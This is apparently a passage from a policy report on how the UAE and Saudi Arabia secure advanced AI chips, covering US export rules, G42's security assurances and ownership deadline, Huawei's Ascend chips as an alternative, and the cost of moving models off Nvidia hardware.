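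The quickest way for the UAE to get advanced chips has been to let American companies import them. The first licences under the May agreement covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 received its own authorisation about six weeks later.

Microsoft's data centres in the UAE are the simplest case. Microsoft imports the chips, runs them and rents out the computing power as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment there, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE* reports that an earlier licence from the Biden administration would bar China, its officials and anyone under sanctions from using the facility. Local customers do not negotiate these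 conditions, but Microsoft has to enforce them to protect its own supply of chips.

Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt project on the new campus, divides the roles differently. G42 funds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. Khazna, a G42 company, constructs the buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 the first two buildings were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment. A UAE Embassy article had forecast that the campus would bring 500 megawatts online that year, but these buildings provide 200 megawatts.

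Ownership of the chips at Stargate UAE is less clear. Oracle obtained licences for projects in the UAE, but TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries under his company's own authorisation would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. Some of the chips in G42's allocation may therefore serve customers of OpenAI and Oracle. American customers are expected to use and sell the computing power from a G42 facility, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

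xAI has planned a data centre with Humain in Saudi Arabia. An American partner helps less there, because even American companies need a licence to bring chips into the country.

The table compares the main arrangements. The last row covers the investments the UAE has promised to make in the United States in return for chips.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who may use them | Who can stop them |
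|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE data centres | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customers that Microsoft and US rules accept | Microsoft, or the US government through orders to Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42, Oracle or both | OpenAI and Oracle | The operators' customers and approved cloud providers | The operators, the US government or, by closing the site, the UAE |
| G42's own clusters | G42 | G42 and Core42 | Customers that pass G42's checks | G42; the US government can stop new chips and restrict some uses |
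| Servers that an Emirati agency buys | The agency | The agency or its contractor | The agency's own users | The agency; the US government can stop new chips and restrict some uses |
| Emirati-funded data centres in the United States | Depends on the investment | Usually an American company | Customers of the operator | The operator or the US government |

The UAE could shut down Stargate UAE by cutting off its electricity, but it could not easily keep the site running if OpenAI and Oracle left. G42 would need the passwords, the management software and engineers who know the system. OpenAI could also withdraw its models, even if the hardware stayed.

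American operators offer strong protection against export restrictions for countries that want to expand their AI capacity and keep it up to date. These operators buy chips in very large numbers, their approval in the UAE has no end date, and they have a strong commercial incentive to offer new models. They protect existing users less reliably, because an operator can end a service for reasons unrelated to the Gulf.

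American ownership also does not protect servers from the war with Iran. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July, according to Just Security.

### Security assurances and distance from China

To make itself acceptable, G42 began by cutting its ties to China. After a US lawmaker urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, Peng Xiao told Bloomberg that the company had already sold all its Chinese investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. G42 also removed Huawei equipment from its operations. It denied the press allegations that had prompted the lawmaker's request.

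In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The deal included an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, according to the UAE Embassy, set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

These concessions did not protect the UAE for long, even from the Biden administration, which had encouraged them. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the administration supported the Microsoft partnership while tightening the rules on chips. The administration published the Diffusion Rule nine months after the deal.

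G42 then had to persuade a new administration. Its spokesperson told Semafor that the company had designed its safeguards to "meet and exceed license conditions". But according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 had little left to offer in the next negotiation because its safeguards already met industry standards.

In February 2026, G42 found something more to offer. It announced a plan for closer monitoring of its American chips, and Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a congressional hearing the next day. As Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports, Helberg described three elements:

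- **Cryptographic tracking.** This would let G42 prove which chips it has and where they are.
- **End-user verification.** G42 would check the identity of everyone who uses the chips.
- **A common operating picture.** American policymakers would get a shared view of the clusters, so that they could see whether anyone had improper access.

The system was not yet in place when Helberg spoke of "total transparency and assurance". In February G42 said only that it intended to develop it, and in March the State Department said G42 and its American partners were exploring the shared view. The UAE Embassy's partnership page later described a pilot.

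The shared view would give American officials evidence for deciding on the next delivery, though it would not in itself let Washington switch anything off. Emirati ministries would need to know how much detail these officials could see. A list of an agency's models and the accounts using them could reveal a good deal about a defence or police system, whereas a record that the agency is using 500 chips for inference reveals little. G42 could protect its government customers by agreeing in advance to share only the chips' location, the customer's identity and the amount of computing power.

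It is hard to know how much these assurances achieved. Saudi Arabia kept warmer relations with Chinese companies, including an agreement for Lenovo to make servers in the kingdom, according to Semafor. Yet Humain and G42 received authorisations of the same size on the same day, despite G42's longer record of concessions. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", so security did matter.

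The UAE gained an advantage only after the war with Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the July rule mainly by the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42, approached the White House directly after the operation began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarises. Distance from China was probably necessary for G42, but the military partnership, which a company cannot plan for, seems to have made the difference.

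### Investment in the United States

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and part of that pledge is tied to chips. According to Reuters' sources, the draft agreement of May 2025 required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. TechInformed reports that American operators received their first licences after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount". In July 2026, the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI data centres with investment in American ones.

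TNW values the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, so matching it with a similar facility in the United States would bring the total to about $60 billion. The second $30 billion would buy the investors a valuable asset that might earn a good return, but they could not spend the same money on data centres in the Gulf.

Chips in a Texas data centre need no export licence because they never leave the United States, so an Emirati investor could keep expanding there even if deliveries to Abu Dhabi stopped. But the chips would be entirely under American jurisdiction. Users in the Emirates would be sure to get computing power from them only if the investor had a contract reserving part of the capacity and American rules allowed those users to use it. The partnership behind Stargate UAE includes Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate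 UAE*.

Investment works best as a bargaining tool before the investor spends the money. The UAE's foreign trade minister said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on its investment pledge, according to TNW. Investing early earns goodwill, but each completed project leaves the UAE with less to withhold if the United States delays a chip delivery.

### G42's deadline in April 2027

The most drastic form of this hedge would be for G42 itself to become an American company. Licence-free access for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, but the two passages in the rule that deal with that date do not quite match.

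According to the preamble of the July rule, the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Under the binding text, in a note below the table of approved companies, the authorisation "shall automatically expire" on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note does not mention ownership. On that wording, G42 could be sold to American owners in March and still lose its approval if BIS gave no notice. BIS could also extend the approval without a sale.

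Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes a US company to mean one with its headquarters in the United States, but the rule leaves the term undefined. G42 could try to become one in at least three ways:

- **A new American parent company.** The present shareholders could keep their stakes, and Abu Dhabi would give up little control.
- **An American headquarters.** Senior managers would have to move, but the owners could stay the same.
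- **A majority of American shareholders.** The present owners would lose their majority and probably their control of the board.

Press reports suggest that G42 has considered taking on American owners. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), a Dubai newspaper article about the same report, said only that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to Americans.

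In September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was to create a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, G42 had made no final decision, and its representative would not comment on confidential discussions. G42's approval is not permanent, even though it already has two prominent American shareholders, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala and the ruling family also hold stakes.

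Who buys the stake could matter as much as its size. The rule extends the approval of the eight listed American companies to their subsidiaries. If Microsoft or Oracle bought a majority, G42 would therefore have a good argument that it no longer needed its own approval. It would also gain the wider STA exception, which it lacks now. If a group of American investment funds bought the same stake, G42 would still depend on BIS for an extension.

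An American G42 could also equip data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries in the November 2026 rule without a licence.

If G42 does not find a buyer, it can apply to BIS for fresh approval. A decision and reply can take 35 days, so G42 would have to apply by 2 March to get an answer by 6 April. Applying well before then would be better, because BIS only has to start updating the list after a positive decision.

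TNW overstates the security of American ownership when it argues that this would turn a licence into "a property right" that G42 would never have to renew. BIS wrote the list of approved American companies and can change it, and being American did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Ownership would remove one fixed deadline, but it would also make G42 more directly subject to American law. For example, American courts could order G42 to hand over data under its control, even if the servers were in Abu Dhabi.

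The cloud behind TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government app, already depends on Microsoft's platform, but an Emirati company, Core42, controls the service. A majority sale would put Core42 under American ownership too. Abu Dhabi could ask for safeguards in the contract, such as keeping the encryption keys, employing its own administrators and requiring long notice before anyone ended the service. Abu Dhabi would have to negotiate these before the sale, while it still controlled the company.

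Government agencies' own approval has no end date, so the department behind TAMM could also buy its own servers and run an open-weight model on them. But if Core42 ran the machines as a contractor after losing its status, BIS might treat it as one of the end users, and the delivery would then need a licence. It would be safest for the department to use its own engineers or an approved American operator. This would protect a core service if the G42 negotiations failed, although the department would have to do work it now buys from a cloud company.

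### The dispute over the July rule

How long these arrangements last depends partly on whether Americans consider the July rule a good bargain. Just Security argues that it is not, because the Trump administration gave away control over computing power, one of the most valuable assets the United States has, for very little. The UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The US government also lost information about the data centres and some of its power to protect the models in them from theft.

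Other critics doubt that the UAE can protect the chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner against Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could "keep a data center secure".

Four days before Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* puts the price at half a billion dollars and counts at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision "corrupt", according to Il Foglio. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and Helberg rejected the suggestion in February 2026, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no party has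 been found to have acted improperly.

Supporters of the rule have several answers. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* (2026) presents the new status as recognition of the country's record as a safe custodian of sensitive technology. The Federal Register notice cites BIS's export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities. Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's stricter rules, arguing that allies who could not buy American technology would turn to China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already treated the November 2025 authorisations as a useful precedent for how the United States deals with partners on AI. The UAE Embassy's article addresses the complaint about trust more directly, saying that trust can only grow "transaction by transaction, agreement by agreement, year by year".

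The published terms require little of the UAE in return, as critics say. The UAE did promise matching investment, but it had already made that promise in 2025. Still, the United States has lost less leverage than the critics claim. G42's approval lasts only nine months, so Washington can set new conditions in April 2027, and the November rule has restored control over large Chinese customers.

The available power also limits how much use G42 can make of its nine months. Just Security warns that Emirati companies can now buy millions of chips, but based on its estimate of their power use, one million GB300s would need almost 2,900 megawatts. The two finished buildings on the campus provide 200 megawatts, and Nagraj reports that their developer is about to deliver another 100 in the emirate of Ajman. Together these could power about 105,000 GB300s, and G42 would have to store any others.

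The argument that the rule may not survive a change of administration is harder to answer. BIS can reverse it without a vote in Congress, and the dispute over World Liberty Financial gives a future administration a political reason to do so. The UAE's defence partnership would weigh against a reversal because a future administration might want to preserve it, although the Biden administration formally recognised the partnership in September 2024 and still published the Diffusion Rule four months later.

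### If Washington reversed the rule

If a new president took office in January 2029 and BIS restored the old licence requirement for the UAE that month, the change would affect only new deliveries. TAMM's users would therefore notice nothing at first, whoever owned the servers.

Growth would suffer first. American operators would probably get licences sooner than Emirati ones, as they did in October 2025, so a ministry that needed more capacity would have to rent it from Microsoft or Oracle. It could keep expanding and using new models, but it would depend more on foreign operators. If G42 had become American by then, it might also get licences early. If the ministry insisted on an Emirati operator, it might have to wait for capacity and run older chips.

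A reversal that also covered cloud services or models would be much worse, because the American operators would have to obey it and the ministry could lose its present service as well as growth. Signing contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and an American-owned G42 would not spread this risk, because the same government could give orders to all three. Emirati investors could not use their American data centres to get around the reversal either.

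This hedge therefore works best against the restrictions the Gulf has mostly faced so far, namely slow licences, quotas and doubts about particular companies. Under those restrictions, a trusted buyer or an American operator can get chips when others cannot. The hedge offers little protection if the US government decides to use the UAE's dependence against it, and the more a government relies on American operators, the less it could keep running on its own.

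## Switching to other makers' chips

A trusted buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can still run short of chips if Nvidia has too few to sell or loses interest in the region. Buying from a second American chipmaker, such as AMD, Cerebras, Qualcomm or Groq, reduces that risk but does not protect the buyer from American export rules, which cover all of these companies. Only a supplier outside American jurisdiction could offer that protection, and the main candidate is Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend accelerators.

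### Depending on Nvidia as a company

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company in November 2026. He had promoted national AI projects to governments and knew the Gulf's leaders personally. Two researchers told Hancock that existing contracts were probably safe. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute pointed out that the deals with G42 and Humain are based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but check more carefully who uses its chips and announce fewer new deals.

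A buyer that has already signed a deal therefore has less to worry about than one still hoping for one. But trouble at Nvidia can make American rules stricter. According to Hancock, members of Congress used the upheaval to argue for adding the chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. New controls would probably apply to AMD's chips too, so they would still affect a buyer that had switched to AMD because of the trouble at Nvidia.

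### Other American chips in the Gulf

AMD has made the most progress of Nvidia's American rivals. In May 2025, AMD and Humain agreed to jointly invest $10 billion in data centres over five years, according to *U.S. to Supply Middle Eastern AI Hubs*. That November, AMD, Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco planned a first data centre of 100 megawatts for the video company Luma AI, according to The American Bazaar. On 31 August 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that systems with AMD's MI355X accelerators were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. It is unclear how much of the first 100 megawatts these systems represent.

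The partners plan to add as much as 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The 250 megawatts would be about three times the 84 megawatts in Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia.

Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion in February 2025 to chips from Groq, which specialises in fast inference and planned to expand its data centre in Dammam. Groq became a weaker hedge against trouble at Nvidia in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder. Humain also announced in October 2025 that it planned to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's inference accelerators, starting in 2026.

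G42 has used Cerebras machines since 2023, but the first ones were in California. It used them to train JAIS, the Arabic model now available to Abu Dhabi's TAMM app. This avoided the need to export chips, but G42 had to rely on computers in the United States.

A second American supplier may not help much in a general shortage either. Nvidia and AMD both have TSMC make their most advanced chips and buy high-bandwidth memory from the same few companies. Groq's first chips came from a different manufacturer and did not use high-bandwidth memory, so they were a better hedge against shortages of that memory or of TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

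Buying from a second supplier also does not give a buyer a second export permit. AMD rates the MI355X at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, more than eight times the main limit in 3A090. Humain's November 2025 authorisation covered 35,000 GB300s "or their equivalent". If the Commerce Department measures equivalence by TPP, Humain could import about 52,500 MI355Xs instead, but each AMD chip would reduce the number of Nvidia chips it could still import.

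### What Huawei's chips can do

Huawei's current family of accelerators is the Ascend 950. The company links 1,024 of them into a cluster with up to 1 exaFLOPS of 8-bit computing power, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). That is about 980 trillion operations per second per chip, or a TPP of roughly 7,800.

The next model, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, 2.4 times that of the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation.

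| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | About 7,800 | 4.0 | In commercial use; supply short |
| Ascend 960DT | About 15,600, if Huawei doubles the 950's performance | 9.6 | Planned for early 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3.35 | In service since 2022 |
| Nvidia GB300 | About 60,000 | 8 | The chip in G42's and Humain's authorisations |

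On these figures, the Ascend 950 does half as much arithmetic as an H100 and about an eighth as much as a GB300. The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, which limits much of inference. The 960DT should move data faster than a GB300 but do only about a quarter of the arithmetic. An operator that mainly runs a chatbot would therefore give up less by choosing Huawei than one that trains large models.

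Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next clusters will link as many as 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Connecting more chips uses more electricity and floor space, which are easier to find in the Gulf than in many other places.

### Whether Huawei can deliver

A buyer would need about 269,000 Ascend 950s to match the peak arithmetic of the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorised for G42. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That many would provide about 60 per cent of the peak arithmetic of G42's authorised GB300s.

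Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply. The company openly admitted the shortage while bringing forward the launch dates of its next chips (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

American controls are one cause of the shortage. They restrict the equipment that Huawei's manufacturers can buy and have cut off Huawei's access to the latest memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei designs the memory for the Ascend 950 itself but has released few details about its production. Washington can therefore limit the supply of Ascend chips to the Gulf without blocking any particular sale.

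Chinese customers will also compete for these chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese accelerators to take 88 per cent of their home market by 2028, according to The Star's *Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028* (2026). UBS expects access to manufacturing capacity and key components to be the main competitive advantage over the next year or two. A Gulf ministry with a small order might have to wait behind DeepSeek and the Chinese cloud companies, unless the Chinese government wanted the sale for diplomatic reasons.

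Customers could also rent other makers' chips. Huawei planned to offer its Ascend 950 cloud service outside China from 30 November 2026. Renting could give a customer computing power sooner than buying, but the customer would depend on a Chinese operator instead of an American one.

### Offers in the Gulf, Egypt and Malaysia

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and telecoms networks in the Gulf for nearly a decade, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Selling AI accelerators there has been much harder. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand chips, and only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the offer led to no completed deal.

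In August 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. It offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 for inference, with an option to use the older 910B for inference instead. If all 2,008 chips were Ascend 950s, their combined TPP would be about 15.7 million, roughly equal to that of 260 GB300s. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

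On 8 September, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric signed agreements for an Egyptian data centre with Nvidia technology and 20 megawatts of initial capacity (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). That could run about 7,000 GB300s, based on Just Security's estimate of power use. The Nvidia chips will need an American licence. It is unclear whether Huawei will still build anything there.

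Malaysia came closer to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 it was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million), according to Bloomberg's sources. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones before. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Malaysia had not signed a contract and that officials regarded the decision as purely commercial.

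US Secretary of State Marco Rubio then called Malaysia's prime minister in late October and asked for American companies to take part. By 9 December, Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). In between, BIS issued its November rule, which covers Malaysia, but there is no clear evidence that the Huawei project influenced the rule.

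In both countries, an offer from Huawei quickly drew American attention. A government can evidently bargain with such an offer without buying the chips. This probably works less well for the UAE, which already has most of what it wants from Washington and could lose it.

### The American guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies against using advanced Chinese accelerators. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on using or servicing items involved in a known violation. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), companies probably developed or produced these chips in violation of American controls. The argument has three steps:

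1. Huawei has been on an American trade blacklist, the Entity List, since 2019. A foreign factory that uses American equipment or software generally needs a licence to make advanced chips for it.
2. BIS presumes that Huawei's suppliers had no such licence, so the chips carry the violation with them wherever they go.
3. Someone who uses a chip and knows that a violation is highly probable may break the law too.

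The guidance matters mainly because of the third step. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS put companies in the United States and abroad on notice. A Gulf data centre would now find it hard to claim ignorance.

The guidance covers Chinese chips that meet the 3A090 limits. The Ascend 950 came out after the guidance, but the same presumption probably applies to it because its TPP of about 7,800 is well above the 4,800 limit. Renting Ascend chips through Huawei's cloud may not be safe either, since the guidance covers using the chips as well as buying them.

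BIS wrote that using the chips "risks violating" its controls, but law firms put it more strongly. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance in effect prohibits both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and that no licence exception applies. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the guidance as effectively requiring a licence for any use. As Stan points out, no government had publicly defied the warning by September 2026, so nobody knows how the United States would enforce it against one.

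For a Gulf operator, a fine would probably matter less than losing American suppliers. Banks might refuse to finance an Ascend cluster, and American engineers could not maintain it without legal risk. BIS could also remove the operator from its list of approved entities or refuse its next licence. Just Security suggests that G42's reported ties to Huawei may already have contributed to American hesitation over chip sales to G42, although the company had removed Huawei equipment from its operations.

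Buying Huawei's chips would be a poor trade for Abu Dhabi while American deliveries continue. An order the size of Huawei's Egyptian bid would add the computing power of a few hundred GB300s and put deliveries of tens of thousands at risk. If the United States had already stopped all deliveries, the UAE would have much less to lose, but it would be asking for Huawei's chips at the same time as any other buyers Washington had cut off.

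### Chinese export controls

China can also restrict supply. In July 2026, its commerce ministry was considering tighter controls on advanced AI models, semiconductor technology and important training data, and consulted companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft on 16 October. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable, and the draft exempts technology that is already public, as many open-weight models are. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's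 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The mention of clusters could affect Ascend buyers because Huawei's main selling point is its method of making thousands of weaker chips work together, and a customer needs some of that knowledge to install, repair and expand a large system. If the final list covered that knowledge, a Gulf operator might need Chinese approval for the cluster while also breaking American rules by using the chips. A buyer of both Nvidia and Huawei chips would have some protection if either the United States or China cut it off, but it would depend on both countries' licensing systems.

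### Designing or making chips in the Gulf

A Gulf company could try to design its own accelerator. Saudi Arabia launched a National Semiconductor Hub in 2024 to attract and support chip design companies. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had discussed building large factory complexes in the UAE, possibly worth more than $100 billion in total.

Designing its own chips would reduce the Gulf's dependence on Nvidia, and an accelerator for Arabic inference could leave out features used only for training. But under the foreign direct product rule, a powerful accelerator made by TSMC for an Emirati company would raise the same export licensing question as a GB300.

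A chip factory in Abu Dhabi would have the same problem, because its machines would need American parts and maintenance. It would also need very reliable supplies of pure water and electricity, and hundreds of specialised engineers. Building one takes years, so it could not help an operator whose next delivery is late. The factory could more realistically make chips below the 3A090 limits, which would be useful in cameras, cars and factories but could not replace a large AI cluster.

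South Korean chip designers offer a partial alternative, since Korean factories also use American equipment. The venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in one of these designers, Rebellions, in 2024. Aramco has also invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Quantum computers cannot run chatbots, but Just Security describes the investment as a way to keep options outside the American and Chinese ecosystems.

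### Moving a model from CUDA to another chip

A customer that uses a model through a cloud service may not notice which chips run it. If Microsoft moved one of its models from Nvidia to AMD chips, Microsoft would do the work. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to do more itself.

The model's weights are just numbers, so they can move to any chip with enough memory. The difficulty lies in the software that performs the calculations. A ministry that wanted to move its chatbot from Nvidia to AMD or Huawei would go through roughly these steps:

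1. **List what depends on CUDA.** Most developers write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that can pass calculations to different makers' software. AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm and Huawei's is CANN. Ordinary PyTorch code often needs few changes, but the ministry's engineers have to find any parts written directly for Nvidia.
2. **Replace the low-level routines.** These short programs, called kernels, do the heavy work, such as multiplying matrices. AMD provides tools that convert much CUDA code automatically. Code for Ascend needs more rewriting because the chip's design is quite different.
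3. **Use a compiler where possible.** Triton lets a programmer write one kernel in a language similar to Python and compile it for different chips. The result may be correct but slow, because each chip works best when it processes data in blocks of a particular size. Engineers then have to tune it.
4. **Install the serving software.** vLLM is a popular open-source program that groups users' requests and manages the memory for their conversations. It has versions for Nvidia, AMD and Ascend. A new model or feature may reach one version later than another.
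5. **Check the answers.** The engineers run the same questions on both systems and compare accuracy, speed and behaviour, including in Arabic.
6. **Move users gradually.** The new system might take 1 per cent of requests at first, then 10 per cent, while the old one stays ready to take them back.

The fifth step is easy to underestimate because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of operations can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such operations, and two makers' chips rarely do them in the same order.

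Most of these differences are harmless, but a tiny change can lead a model to choose a different word and continue the sentence differently. Number formats cause larger differences. For example, Huawei's 910C lacks native support for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek's models use, so engineers usually convert the weights to 8-bit integers. They must then check that the conversion has not made the model worse at the ministry's tasks.

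Staff also have to learn the new system. Engineers who know Nvidia's error codes may not recognise the signs of a failing Ascend chip, and their monitoring programs and repair procedures have to change. Faults will probably take longer to fix until the engineers have some experience.

### What migration costs

A rough formula separates the work that an operator does once from the extra hardware it needs:

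Cost = F + N × p / e

F is the cost of moving the software, N is the number of new chips needed if the software used them fully, p is the price per chip, and e is the share of the chips' full performance that the operator gets.

For example, if ten engineers costing $300,000 a year each need six months, F is $1.5 million. An operator that needs 1,000 chips at $40,000 each would pay $40 million if e were 1. If it gets only 80 per cent of the expected performance, it needs 1,250 chips, which adds $10 million, much more than the engineers' work costs.

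For an operator that needs only 50 chips, the hardware costs $2 million at full performance, so the same engineering work adds 75 per cent to that cost. Small operators therefore have more reason to rely on standard software and widely used models, for which others have already done most of the engineering. A government could also pay for the migration once and share the result among its agencies.

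### Measured performance

Other makers' chips can come close to Nvidia's in public tests when engineers tune the software well. In the April 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the performance of AMD's MI325X came within 3 to 7 per cent of that of Nvidia's H200 when both ran Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. The companies had tuned their software carefully for that test, so a ministry running its own Arabic model might see a larger gap.

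The most useful comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's uses DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model. In June 2025, Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow reported that each Huawei 910C generated 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) per second, with users waiting less than 50 milliseconds for each token. DeepSeek had reported about 14,800 tokens per second from a server with eight Nvidia H800s, or 1,850 per chip.

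Although the two results are almost equal, the comparison favours Huawei because its engineers tested their own product under controlled conditions, whereas DeepSeek's figure was an average from a live service. The 910C's output also fell to 538 tokens per second when each token had to reach users within 15 milliseconds. Still, the test shows that the chip Malaysia considered can serve a large model at a useful speed.

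Both comparisons are with older Nvidia chips. The GB300 has almost four times the TPP of the H100, so a chip that matches the H800 is still far behind what G42 and Humain can now buy.

### Why inference moves more easily than training

DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but increasingly run them on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times. These companies have some of the best engineers in the field and strong political reasons to use domestic chips, so their continued use of Nvidia chips for training is good evidence that training is harder to switch to other chips than running a trained model.

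Inference is easier to move to another maker's chips than training. Both involve calculating the model's answer, but training must also work backwards through the same calculations to find out how to adjust each weight, which needs more kernels. Small numerical errors can also build up over weeks of training, and engineers may discover them only after the run has gone wrong. With inference, they can compare the new system's answers with the old system's within minutes.

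Inference also needs fewer chips working together than training does. A ministry could put one copy of its model on eight AMD chips and keep the other copies on Nvidia servers. If the AMD server failed, the others could serve its users. In a large training run, one slow or faulty connection can hold up thousands of chips. Mixing two makers' chips in the same run is usually impractical.

Training on other makers' chips is possible. G42 trained JAIS on Cerebras machines, and in 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei used about 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical computing power, and had the advantage of being able to consult their designers.

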